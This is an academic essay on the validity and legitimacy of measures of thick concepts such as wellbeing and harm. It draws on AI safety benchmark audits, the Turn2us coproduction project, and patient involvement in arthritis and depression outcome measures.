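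Psychometricians' best reply is that researchers are applying a good method badly. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, agrees that the validity of many popular measures is unknown, and calls for the rigorous, quantitative tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. A precise network would predict how strongly wellbeing should correlate with money and with friendship, so two measures that gave opposite answers could not both pass. Psychometricians can also defend a short list of mood words if a longer one gives nearly the same results. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that PANAS may be a reasonable measure, and did not try to establish how common the problem is.

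This reply answers the complaint about plausible correlations wherever a theory is precise enough to make such predictions. It is much less convincing about importance. Better statistics could show that 20 words measure one thing, and how accurately, but not that this thing matters most in a good life. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes evaluating theories separately from validating tests, which would at least make it obvious when researchers had only validated a test.

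Alexandrova and Haybron want scientists to consult the philosophical literature, which scientists could do without involving the people whose wellbeing they measure. Their argument therefore doesn't by itself support participation. Whether those people have a right to be involved is a question of legitimacy, and a measure could be valid without being legitimate.

### What studies of AI benchmarks have found

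Bean and colleagues chose their 445 benchmarks by screening conference papers, then read each one closely to see how it defined and tested its construct. Only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, while the rest had a contested one or none. Drawing on the same review, Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that slightly under half of the benchmarks had no reported validation, either by argument or by data. Some of these may still be valid, but readers have no evidence that they are. The review covers tests of skill as well as tests of conduct, so its figures are not specific to harm or respect.

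*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks their designers already knew about, usually with fixed prompts. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The researchers coded the papers by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

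Yu and colleagues also object that safety scores are proxies for proxies. Designers turn an idea like safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the replies to a number whose relationship to actual harm is unknown. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests it didn't refuse by how often each type appears in a collection of real conversations, and estimated roughly one failure per 100,000 messages for self-harm and seven for hate. Similar refusal rates can therefore imply quite different failure rates in real use, though the estimate assumes that the model handles real requests as it handles test prompts.

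Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

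The capability benchmarks showed good convergence but poor discrimination. For example, knowledge rankings agreed with reasoning rankings about as well as rankings within each concept agreed with each other. For several safety concepts, even convergence was poor. Pairs of benchmarks for bias, or for refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. A buyer comparing two models for bias could therefore find that two benchmarks rank them in opposite order. A concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

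The scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than the concept. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure. When Desai and colleagues compared judge-scored benchmarks with all the others, a shared scoring method strongly predicted similar rankings, but a shared concept did not. When they divided the benchmarks into three formats, format and concept both had an effect, but the effect of format was about twice as large.

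BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may largely measure reasoning when testers score it by accuracy. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

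In their October 2026 audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues used Borsboom and colleagues' theory to ask whether a tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests exists as a single attribute in HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests from Stanford. Four of its datasets seemed relevant, but three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

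Stewart and colleagues analysed how 81 models did on 398 HarmBench items. These were 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models graded each reply, and it passed only if both gave it a perfect mark. They then hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, assuming either one underlying ability or several. The best version with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. Assuming a separate ability for each type of request reduced the error to 0.258.

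Refusing direct requests and refusing contextual ones were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785, but copyright was less closely related to either. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised. Even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted the results slightly better than one.

A single score can also create misleading differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still had different pass rates on 13 items. Matching them within each type of request reduced the number to one. The evidence is limited because the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and the second matching method may hide some real differences.

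On Borsboom and colleagues' theory, the overall HarmBench score is therefore not a valid measure of a single tendency to refuse. It could still be useful as a deliberate composite. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not rise and fall together. But someone has to choose the weights in a composite, as with the invented chatbots X and Y.

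### Which faults participation could repair

Participation could help most with missing content and missing weights. People affected by a system can describe harms that its designers never put in the prompts, and can say which failures are serious and which are merely annoying. Yu and colleagues recommend asking affected communities whether test scenarios match the harms they experience, and want benchmark designers to state whose values they used. Participation would probably not settle a contested definition, but it could show what the disagreement is about.

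Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental distress, shows how easily experts end up making these decisions. Its severity levels come from a clinical scale, and experts converted them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The researchers then checked the judge model against expert ratings of 30 replies. Clinicians have good reasons for their view of severity, but teenagers might give more weight to a cold or lecturing reply, particularly if it would put them off asking for help again.

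Other faults need technical work. If nearly every model passes a test, its designers need harder items, and if judge models distort the rankings, testers need to compare different scoring methods. Participants would not be much help with BBQ, because the question about Maria and John looks like a sensible test of bias. Researchers needed rankings from dozens of models to see that something else was affecting the scores. Estimating how often a harm occurs also requires data on real use, since affected people can report what happened to them but not how many others had the same experience.

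Participation could also lower measured agreement between annotators. Benchmark developers usually want that agreement to be high, because a score that depends heavily on who did the labelling is unreliable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Some saw disagreement as an obstacle to a valid benchmark, and others as a sign that people really differ about safety. One developer of a mental health benchmark had held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even the clinicians struggled to agree on what was harmful.

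Training like this can correct misunderstandings, but also teach annotators to set aside views they have thought through. Bringing in people with more varied experience would probably lower agreement further. Whether that made the measure worse would depend on why they disagreed, and an agreement statistic alone doesn't show whether an annotator was careless or has a different idea of harm.

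## The argument that affected people must help define the measure

Alexandrova and Fabian argue that when a measure of a thick concept feeds into public policy, the responsible course is to define it with the people whose lives it may change. Their main example is wellbeing, but they expect the approach to work for many other thick concepts. They argue directly for giving affected people a say, which doesn't follow from the fact that those people know useful things. A testing team could learn about missing harms from complaints or interviews and still write the definition alone.

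### The argument in steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wellbeing is a thick concept, so nobody can define it for measurement without judging what is good for people.
2. Researchers can handle this judgement in three ways. They can remove the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, make the judgement themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process.
3. If the research is close to policy, researchers who use a technical term neglect their duty to foresee and prevent misuse of their work.
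4. If they make the judgement themselves, they risk imposing their values on people who don't share them, because no definition of wellbeing is clearly better than all the others.
5. A political process can avoid both faults, but it is legitimate only if it takes account of the value judgements of the people whose lives the research may affect.
6. So, other things being equal, researchers working close to policy should define wellbeing through a process that includes those people.

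The phrase "other things being equal" leaves room for exceptions, such as a measure that a hospital needs within a week.

Alexandrova and Fabian think the list in step 2 is probably complete. An evaluator who publishes scores under several definitions and lets readers choose still faces the same three options, because somebody has to decide which definitions to include.

### Making the concept a technical term

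Scientists often give an ordinary word a new meaning. Newton's "mass" may not be what people had meant by the word, but that hardly matters, because the new concept explained so much. A wellbeing researcher could likewise announce that "wellbeing" means only life satisfaction. According to Alexandrova and Fabian, no wellbeing researcher puts it so bluntly. But many justify a definition by saying that it suits their dataset or matches earlier studies, without arguing that it captures what is good for people.

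The philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961) explicitly defended this approach in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*. He was answering critics who thought that fact and value are inseparable in the study of human behaviour. One had argued that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp that never used the word "cruelty" would read as bitter satire. Nagel conceded that many apparently factual descriptions contain value judgements, and that the two are often hard to separate. But he thought the critics had confused two senses of "value judgement". In one sense, people appraise something, approving or disapproving of it because of an ideal they hold. In the other, they characterise it by estimating how far it fits a recognised type.

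His example was anaemia, in which an animal has too few red blood cells and is less able to keep its temperature steady. A vet can assess how anaemic a dog is without saying whether the condition is bad. In the same way, an annotator who grades a reply against a company's safety policy is characterising the reply, and can do so accurately even if they think the policy is far too strict.

Nagel's distinction explains how scoring can be objective once a definition exists. But he limited characterising to types that are "commonly recognized (and more or less clearly defined)". Anaemia meets that condition fairly well, because vets broadly agree on what a normal blood count is. "Harmful reply" doesn't meet it until someone has defined the term and others have accepted the definition. Someone therefore still has to make the value judgement, but before scoring rather than during it.

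### Keeping the judgement among researchers

Other researchers admit that they are making a value judgement and defend it with their own moral views or the consensus of their discipline. Traditional economists usually define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, while psychologists tend to define it in terms of states of mind. Admitting the judgement is more candid than using a technical term, but the people whose wellbeing is at issue still have no say in it.

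*Limits to co-production in philosophy of measurement* (Manders, 2024), a master's thesis in philosophy, describes a team of health researchers who wanted a single definition of "empowerment" for all chronically ill patients. They adopted one from the World Health Organization with four parts: participation, knowledge, skills and a supportive environment. Of the 35 studies they had reviewed, 22 were about people with type 2 diabetes. Someone with a different illness could reasonably doubt that the definition was written with them in mind.

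Researchers sometimes defend a measure as democratic without consulting anyone about it. For example, supporters of life satisfaction surveys say the question lets people judge their lives by whatever they consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that this gives the measure democratic legitimacy only in a formal sense, because nobody asks the respondents whether life satisfaction fairly represents their views about wellbeing, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 can capture those views.

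Alexandrova and Fabian still accept a technical term when a study is highly theoretical, explores new ground and is far from any application. They also accept that researchers might make the value judgement themselves when the exact definition doesn't matter, for instance because an effect appears under every definition of wellbeing. An evaluator could check whether the definition matters by comparing results under different definitions, as with the invented chatbots X and Y. Their ranking reversed between the two definitions of harm, so a buyer choosing between them needs to settle which definition is right. The buyer wouldn't have needed to if X had produced fewer harmful replies under both.

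### Who contributes what in coproduction

A political process could take many forms, including surveys, public consultations and citizens' assemblies. Alexandrova and Fabian recommend coproduction, "an arrangement for sharing power and responsibility" in defining thick concepts and developing measures of them. Coproduction requires everyone involved to recognise that each group of stakeholders has its own expertise, and the finished measure has to meet the demands of each kind of expertise as far as possible.

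Alexandrova and Fabian combine this with a three-step theory of measurement by Norman Bradburn, Nancy Cartwright and Jonathan Fuller. Characterisation means defining the concept and its boundaries, much like systematization in AI evaluation. Representation means choosing a scale and showing that it matches the structure of the concept. Procedures are the rules for applying the scale to real cases, such as who asks the questions and when. Anyone can contribute at any step, but Alexandrova and Fabian expect each group to know more about some steps than others.

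| Group and expertise | Characterisation | Representation | Procedures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public, especially people who use a service: lived experience | Major role: they know what the concept involves in daily life | Minor role: daily life seldom requires putting numbers on it | Major role: they are the ones filling in the forms |
| Researchers: theories and measurement | Major role: they know the existing definitions and their problems | Major role: they know how to build and test scales | Minor role, unless they run surveys themselves |
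| Policymakers and service providers: delivery | Minor role | Minor role | Major role: they know which questions are unclear, too long or off-putting |

One person can fill more than one of these roles, as a researcher who has lived in poverty might. The division of labour is a hypothesis. Alexandrova and Fabian offer no data showing that service providers have less to contribute on what wellbeing is, and a nurse or social worker might well disagree.

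Coproduction also goes further than the open debate about definitions that Wallach and colleagues recommend for AI evaluation, because it gives affected people a share in the final decision.

Sharing decisions at every step has drawbacks. In health research, patients often help to design a questionnaire, which psychometricians then test. The psychometricians may drop an item with poor statistical properties even though patients consider it crucial to their quality of life. Alexandrova and Fabian think this is sometimes right but hard to defend as a general rule, since statistical validation itself involves disputed judgement calls. They accept that giving patients a say at this stage may lead to technical compromises. They also acknowledge that coproduction may not suit national statistics, where the population is too large and varied for close discussion.

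### The Turn2us project

To show that coproduction is feasible, Alexandrova and Fabian describe a project they carried out with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants, helps people claim welfare benefits and campaigns against poverty. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for people in financial hardship, so it could monitor whether its work was helping them thrive.

The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which drew 1,550 responses. It asked people what thriving meant to them, how they felt about the classic theories of wellbeing, and what others misunderstood about thriving in circumstances like theirs. Respondents cared little about being in a good mood and more about having a sense of purpose and being free from anxiety.

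A working group of 12 people then took over: four with experience of financial hardship, five members of the charity's staff and three academics. Everyone interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups, so the academics were interviewed too. After 23 interviews, the academics picked out common themes, which the working group debated until it agreed on a preliminary theory. The theory went to the charity's board for comment and then to a workshop, where 12 other people with experience of hardship examined it and mostly asked for changes to the wording and presentation. The project ended with a second newsletter survey that invited readers to comment on the report.

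The charity paid participants who had experienced hardship the London living wage. The chair drew up a written agreement on respectful behaviour to stop anyone dominating the discussion.

Turn2us' *A Model of Thriving*, the resulting report, divides thriving into means, process and outcomes. Means are the resources people need to be who they want to be. Some are practical, such as housing, health, time to plan and access to the legal system. Others concern justice, such as freedom from racism and domestic violence. With these in place, people can begin the process of finding out which activities and values suit them. The outcomes are signs that someone is thriving, and include strong relationships, a sense of purpose, control over one's life and being at peace with oneself. The group pictured this as a tree, with means as roots and soil, process as trunk and branches, and outcomes as leaves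 and flowers.

The interviews help explain why money is only part of the model. One participant had earned a very good salary while depressed. Another had been poor for a year but felt she was thriving, because she was resting, talking to people and helping others.

The project was a proof of concept that produced a definition and some possible questionnaire items, but no validated scale. Most of the work went into characterisation, some into procedures and less into representation. The charity had already found existing measures unsuitable. Surveys based on the capabilities approach, which asks what people are able to do and be, were too long for someone desperate for help, and questions about subjective wellbeing barely registered the changes its help made. The group concluded that different parts of the charity would need different measures, which Turn2us wanted to develop as it put the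 theory to use. The project therefore doesn't show that a coproduced concept can become a good scale. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, doubts that measures built around stakeholders' values can generally become successful quantitative ones.

Support for the theory among the charity's wider users is also hard to judge, because only 17 people out of a readership of about 5,000 answered the final survey. They gave the report an average of 4.06 out of 5 for reflecting their thoughts and experiences, but people who disliked it may not have replied. The charity recruited participants from its list of people interested in coproduction, and sometimes removed people from that list for being dismissive or domineering. This probably made the discussions more productive and the participants less typical.

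The academics also kept a good deal of influence. Two of them analysed the interviews, largely because the other participants had neither the time nor the training. One of the two had already argued publicly against defining wellbeing by mood or life satisfaction, so the small part that happiness plays in the theory may partly reflect that academic's views. But participants rejected the academics' early drafts of a model as too technical and preferred the tree.

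The project shows that people with very different backgrounds can agree on a detailed definition of a thick concept. Turn2us evidently found the method useful, since its *Co-Production Framework 2026* (2026) still describes coproduction as a core foundation of the charity's work. But no separate team of academics wrote a definition for comparison, so nobody knows how different theirs would have been.

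### Whether a declared definition misleads anyone

Someone who favours technical terms could object to step 3. If a company states that "harmful" means "containing dangerous instructions", anyone who reads the definition knows what the score covers. Readers who care about demeaning advice can look elsewhere, so nobody is misled.

Alexandrova and Fabian reply that researchers are responsible for the foreseeable uses of their work as well as its accuracy. They cite UK economists who identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Acting on such a finding could redirect welfare spending, and could lead to coercion if therapy became a condition of unemployment benefits. Stating clearly that "wellbeing" means life satisfaction would do little to help a claimant who was required to attend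 therapy.

They add that scientists owe it to the communities that support them to study what those communities care about. People who ask whether a policy improves wellbeing don't get an answer if the researcher has quietly changed the question. Defenders of neutrality sometimes reply that value judgements would damage public trust in science, but refusing to deal with what people care about might damage it too.

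The objection is much stronger if the researcher also gives up the evaluative word. A developer who published a "rate of dangerous instructions" would be making a limited claim that few readers would take as a general verdict on the model. Developers who want the approval that comes with "harmless" can't also claim that the word is merely technical. Plain labels may also contain hidden evaluations. One definition that Manders discusses describes empowered diabetes patients as those who understand their illness and can make the "right" choices about their care, so somebody has to decide which choices are right.

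### Whether ethicists know better

Step 4 seems to undervalue expertise. Moral philosophers spend their careers studying what makes a life go well, and they know which theories have absurd consequences. Perhaps they should define wellbeing, just as engineers define what counts as a safe bridge.

Alexandrova and Fabian reply that no theory of wellbeing is uncontroversially the best, and that a theory's respected philosophical origins don't give it authority over the public. Some researchers cite Aristotle and others cite Bentham, but the people they study may agree with neither. The comparison with bridges also fails, because engineers largely agree on what counts as a collapse, while ethicists disagree about what counts as a good life. Whoever appoints the ethicist is therefore choosing between rival values, and may do so without realising it.

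Disagreement among experts doesn't show that other people know more, but steps 4 and 5 don't require them to. Citizens have a right to vote on taxes even though most of them know less economics than the finance minister. By the same reasoning, claimants have a right to a say in a definition of wellbeing that may determine who gets a benefit. Ethicists could still contribute plenty to coproduction, for example by pointing out that two items in a draft definition conflict.

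### Adaptive preferences

People who live with deprivation for a long time may come to want and expect less. Philosophers and economists call these lowered expectations adaptive preferences, an idea closely associated with the economist Amartya Sen. If researchers take account of these people's values, as step 5 requires, they may build the low expectations into the measure, and a policy that left people deprived could then score well.

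Participants in the Turn2us project raised this problem themselves. One said she would have described herself as satisfied while living with an abusive husband, and realised she had been wrong only after a divorce and a long period of reflection. Her example counts most against life satisfaction scores, because a survey would only have recorded her answer, whereas a group discussing what thriving involves might notice the problem. The Turn2us model includes freedom from domestic violence among the means of thriving, so under that model her reported satisfaction would not have been enough to show that she was thriving.

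But she recognised the mistake after she had left. People who are still in such a marriage, or too exhausted to attend a workshop, are probably the most likely to have adapted and the least likely to take part. Recruiting both people who have left a bad situation and people who are still in it would help, but wouldn't remove the problem. Experts can also underestimate what deprived people could have, particularly if they have only seen those people deprived.

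### Mistakes about one's own good

Even people who have never been deprived can be wrong about what is good for them. According to Turn2us, many members of the working group recalled times when they had thought they were thriving but later decided they had been following misguided values. Gladys, a single mother, said her earlier idea of thriving had come from society, which told her she should be married and settled in a home.

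These cases show that people can misjudge their own lives, and that the same people corrected the mistake. Gladys changed her mind after trying to live by the earlier idea, and she says others still pity her for the life she now prefers. An outside expert with conventional views might have agreed with her earlier self.

Step 5 can also hold even if people's judgements are often wrong, because taking account of them doesn't mean deferring to them. In coproduction no group's expertise is supposed to dominate, so researchers and practitioners can challenge what participants say. But if researchers can overrule participants whenever they think them mistaken, participation may be an empty formality. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that participatory projects can turn into box-ticking or public relations, and that there is no simple way to prevent this.

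Manders also objects to Alexandrova and Fabian's view that people who have a say in a definition share responsibility for its consequences. Manders argues that this is unfair to chronically ill patients, who can't easily foresee the effects of a definition of empowerment once hospitals adopt it, and who may be among those it harms. This seems a fair objection to equal responsibility, but it isn't a reason to deny patients a say, since an organisation can share a decision with people and still take the blame if it goes wrong.

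### Legitimacy and validity

The six steps lead to a conclusion about what researchers owe to the people they study, so the argument is about legitimacy. None of the steps mentions whether the resulting measure is accurate. Political theorists use "legitimacy" for whatever justifies a state's power over its citizens. Alexandrova and Fabian apply it to researchers' power to define concepts that governments act on, and they present it as a requirement in addition to the usual scientific ones. Similarly, the charity Turn2us said in a November 2021 statement, *Lived experts lead on developing a new way of tackling poverty*, that the role of people with lived experience improved the theory's legitimacy.

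A legitimate measure can still be invalid. For example, a questionnaire that everyone helped to write can be so confusing that the answers mean nothing. The argument therefore needs a further premise to conclude that a measure is less valid because affected people had no part in defining it. One possible premise is about evidence, and another is about what the construct is.

The evidential version is that affected people have evidence about the construct that others lack, so a measure defined without them will probably omit something or give it the wrong weight. Alexandrova and Fabian come close to this when they say that lived experience gives people a unique grasp of a concept's content and boundaries, and that combining the three kinds of expertise gives a measure its best chance of success. Experts alone might still write a complete definition, and they might get the same evidence by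 interviewing affected people or spending time with them, as Williams's insightful observer would. The evidential version is therefore a better argument for listening to affected people than for sharing power with them. But people who are only interviewed have less opportunity to say that the interviewer is asking the wrong questions.

Researchers could test the evidential version of the argument by asking one team to define a concept with affected people and another to define it without them. This version would lose support if the two teams repeatedly produced the same content, or if the items that only the first team included made no difference to the scores. If the experts on the second team saw those items and agreed that they had missed something important, the argument would be stronger.

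The Turn2us project provides only weak evidence for this argument. Several of its outcomes match self-determination theory, an established psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Much of the model's account of means resembles the capabilities approach. But self-determination theory barely covers basic needs or justice, and participants thought that surveys based on capabilities missed the process of discovering one's own values.

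On the constitutive version of the argument, the values of affected people partly determine what the construct is, so experts who ignore those values are measuring something else, however much evidence they have. If disabled people had thought carefully about being called "inspirational" and didn't mind it, that would, on this version, do much to make the remark respectful. An expert who still counted it as an insult would be applying a different concept.

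Cases where people are wrong about their own good count against the constitutive version. If the woman with the abusive husband was doing badly while she thought she was doing well, her values at the time didn't determine how well she was doing. Some theories of wellbeing go further and hold that certain things, such as health or friendship, are good for people whether or not they value them. A defender can reply that only considered values count, meaning those that people hold after reflection and with enough information. But someone then has to decide how much reflection is enough. And if "considered" just means "correct about what is good for them", people's values no longer determine what is good for them.

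Even if the constitutive version is true, it doesn't strictly require participation, because researchers could survey people about what they value and build the measure from the answers. People would need to take part only if they work out their values through discussion, or if what counts as respect depends on what they have actually agreed to. The Turn2us participants thought that people discover what suits them over time, which gives some reason to think that a single survey would miss values people haven't yet worked out.

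The constitutive version is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of insulin harms the patient who takes it, whatever that patient values. But whether a nickname is insulting or affectionate depends heavily on how the people it refers to see it.

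## Wellbeing measures written by experts, and what changed when others joined

Health research partly tests whether affected people know things about a construct that experts miss. Professionals wrote several measures of illness on their own, and later revised them after consulting patients or the public. Comparing the two versions is less reliable than an experiment with two separate teams, because other things changed in the meantime. Health is also an easier case than harm or respect, since doctors and patients usually both want the patient to get better. But health researchers have been consulting affected people for much longer than AI evaluators have, and some of the results are clear.

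### Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis

Rheumatoid arthritis is a chronic disease that inflames the joints. In the early 1990s, European and North American trials of its treatments measured different outcomes, which made their results very hard to combine. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) describes how this problem led to OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), a series of conferences that began in Maastricht in 1992. OMERACT develops core outcome sets, which are short lists of results that every trial of a disease should measure and report. Patients did not help draw up the first sets.

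The early sets included physical function, joint examinations, blood tests for inflammation and the doctor's overall assessment. Bacci, DeLozier and colleagues (2017) report in *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness* that later research with patients found the sets had missed fatigue, sleep, general wellness, morning stiffness, and the social and psychological difficulty of coping with the disease.

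ACR20, a standard way of deciding whether a patient has responded to a drug, shows the effect of such a gap. The patient's counts of tender and swollen joints must both improve by at least 20%, and so must at least three of five other results: the patient's pain, the patient's overall rating of the disease, the doctor's overall rating, physical function and a blood marker of inflammation. A patient could meet these conditions and count as a success while still being too exhausted to cook dinner. Patients supply three of the five results themselves, but they do so by answering questions that other people chose, much like annotators who label replies under somebody else's definition of harm.

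Patients first joined OMERACT in 2002, and fatigue emerged as a major outcome at a workshop on their perspective that year. Bacci and colleagues cite estimates that 42% to 90% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have fatigue, and patients rank only pain as more bothersome. Participants at the 2002 meeting agreed to consider fatigue for the core set. Another patient workshop in 2007 and a task force of American and European rheumatologists in 2008 then recommended that all trials report it. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, say that fatigue is now in the core set and that trials widely measure it. By then, 46 patients from 12 countries had taken part in the conferences.

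This is good evidence that affected people can find missing content, because the professionals reviewed the patients' additions and agreed that they belonged. Patients and professionals often produce different lists, and the difference alone doesn't show whose list is better.

The case is weaker evidence for sharing power. Rheumatologists might have learned the same thing by surveying patients about what bothered them most, and then revised the set themselves. Kirwan and de Wit are also insiders, who relied on their own experience of OMERACT, its publications and conversations with long-term participants. But the professionals had ten years to run such a survey and act on it, and fatigue became a priority only once patients were at the conference.

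The World Health Organization (WHO) has a classification of everything that illness can affect, from sleep to employment, and researchers chose 76 of its categories as the core set for rheumatoid arthritis. *Validation of the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health Core Set* reports that when other researchers checked the list with patients, the patients confirmed 71 of the 76 categories and raised 57 more that it didn't cover. Professionals therefore seem to be much better at keeping out irrelevant material than at covering everything relevant. Some of the 57 categories may have mattered to only a few patients, so a good core set wouldn't necessarily include them all.

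Even after fatigue was named, there was no agreed way to measure it, since neither the 2007 workshop nor the 2008 task force endorsed a particular questionnaire. The Turn2us project stopped at a similar stage, with a definition but no validated scale. Arthritis researchers went further by interviewing patients about the words they used, and found that 71% said "tiredness" while only 46% said "fatigue". In the resulting question, patients rate their worst tiredness that day from 0 to 10.

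Bacci and colleagues tested the question in two drug trials with 1,305 and 684 patients. Patients whose disease was stable gave very similar answers from one period to the next, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.9, where 1 means perfect agreement. Average tiredness in the larger trial fell from 5.8 to 4.0 over 12 weeks, with a significantly larger drop among patients who met the ACR20 conditions than among those who didn't. Several of the researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which makes the drug, and nobody compared the question with one written without patients. Still, the results show that something patients asked for can be made into a reliable scale.

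The same symptom was also reported in myositis, a group of diseases that inflame the muscles. Mecoli, Regardt and colleagues (2019), in *Abstracts of scientific contributions to GCOM 2019*, considered the patient questionnaires in the existing core set inadequate. One covers physical function and the other is a single rating of disease activity. Eleven focus groups and three rounds of surveys with patients, carers and health workers led to wide agreement on four subjects: muscle symptoms, fatigue, physical activity and pain.

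OMERACT has also given patients more formal roles than they had in 2002. When it revised the core set for psoriatic arthritis, five patients were partners in the working group and another sat on the steering group, according to *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research*. Focus groups in seven countries provided further views.

Researchers may still not use the finished set. *Are OMERACT recommendations followed in clinical trials on fibromyalgia?* reviewed 105 studies of fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Of these, 96.2% assessed fatigue, but only 8.6% covered every subject that OMERACT requires. Tenderness probably accounts for most of the shortfall, since only 17.1% assessed it.

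### Recovery from depression

Depression has no blood test or joint count, so researchers depend on rating scales. The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology has 16 questions covering nine areas from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual: sad mood, concentration, self-criticism, suicidal thoughts, interest, energy, sleep, appetite or weight, and being slowed down or agitated. The total is the sum of the nine scores. A patient whose total falls low enough counts as being in remission, which most clinicians regard as the best result of treatment.

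None of the nine areas covers work, friendships or family, so somebody who sleeps well and no longer feels sad could score close to zero without having gone back to work or seen a friend.

In *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression*, Kan, Jörg and colleagues (2020) asked 11 patients and seven clinicians in the Netherlands what counts as a good result. The patients met in three focus groups, and the clinicians gave individual interviews. Most patients talked about getting out of bed, keeping up daily activities, and seeing friends and family again. More than half wanted to learn how to prevent or spot the next episode, and about half had come to see managing the illness as a goal in itself. No patient with recurrent or chronic depression named freedom from symptoms as a goal. Some patients thought their clinicians relied too heavily on rating scales.

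All seven clinicians named a reduction in symptoms, but they also all wanted patients to resume their social and personal roles, and most mentioned quality of life and the patient's own goals. The two groups agreed on these points, and the scales covered less than either group wanted. Clinicians who treat depression would probably have written a broader measure than the ones researchers use in trials, so bringing in a different kind of professional might have closed part of the gap.

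The patients still drew a distinction that the clinicians did not, between a first episode, after which people hope to return to their old lives, and an illness that keeps coming back. Around 85% of patients in specialist care have another episode within 15 years. Several patients with long experience of depression said they could find a new and satisfying way to live while still having some symptoms. On a scale that defines success as the absence of symptoms, such a person would count as a treatment failure.

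Eleven patients are too few to show how common these views are, and most of them had been depressed several times, which may explain why they cared less about a full cure. In *Differences in Perceptions of Major Depressive Disorder Symptoms and Treatment Priorities*, Baune and Christensen (2019) report a larger but less open-ended survey of 2,008 patients and 1,046 doctors in eight countries. Patients said which phase of depression they were in and described their current symptoms. Doctors described the last patient they had treated in each phase.

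| Phase of depression | Patients' difficulty in daily life (own rating) | Patients' difficulty in daily life (doctors' rating) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acute | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| Improving | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Remission | 33.4 | 22.7 |

These are average scores on a 24-item questionnaire about everyday functioning, where higher scores mean more difficulty. Patients and doctors agreed closely about the worst phase and disagreed more as patients got better. The pattern was similar for symptoms. In remission, 80% of patients reported mood symptoms and 63% reported trouble with functions such as memory and concentration, while doctors reported these in 59% and 45% of their patients.

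The survey can't show that doctors overlook what their own patients feel, because the doctors weren't describing the patients who took part. Patients also chose their own phase of illness, and some who ticked "remission" might not have met a doctor's definition of it. One of the two authors worked for Lundbeck, a drug company that sells antidepressants and could benefit if doctors treated remaining symptoms for longer.

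An earlier study that Baune and Christensen cite provides more direct evidence. All its patients met the definition of remission on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, one of the main scales in drug trials, yet about half did not consider themselves in remission. These patients also had worse anxiety, functioning and quality of life than the others, so they weren't simply using the word "remission" in an unusual way.

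There are two possible explanations. The scale may leave out things that matter for recovery, such as functioning, in which case its designers need to add them. Or it may cover the right things but set the threshold for remission too generously, which an expert could correct with better data and without redefining recovery. The patients who disagreed also reported more depression, which suggests that the threshold is at least part of the problem. The depression studies show that the usual definition of success is too narrow for many patients, but they are weaker evidence than the arthritis case because no revised scale exists to compare with the old one.

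### The weight given to blindness

Governments and charities that fund health care need to compare conditions as different as blindness and back pain. Many use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life. DALYs are calculated by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they lose by living in poor health (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). The years lost to poor health depend on a disability weight for each condition, where 0 means perfect health and 1 means a loss as great as being dead.

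A disability weight is a highly explicit value judgement, and the weight for blindness has changed twice. Taylor (2022) recalls in *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* that early estimates put it at about 0.6. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different diseases worldwide, later recalibrated its weights with a large survey, and the figure for blindness fell to 0.195. The WHO then revised it to 0.338.

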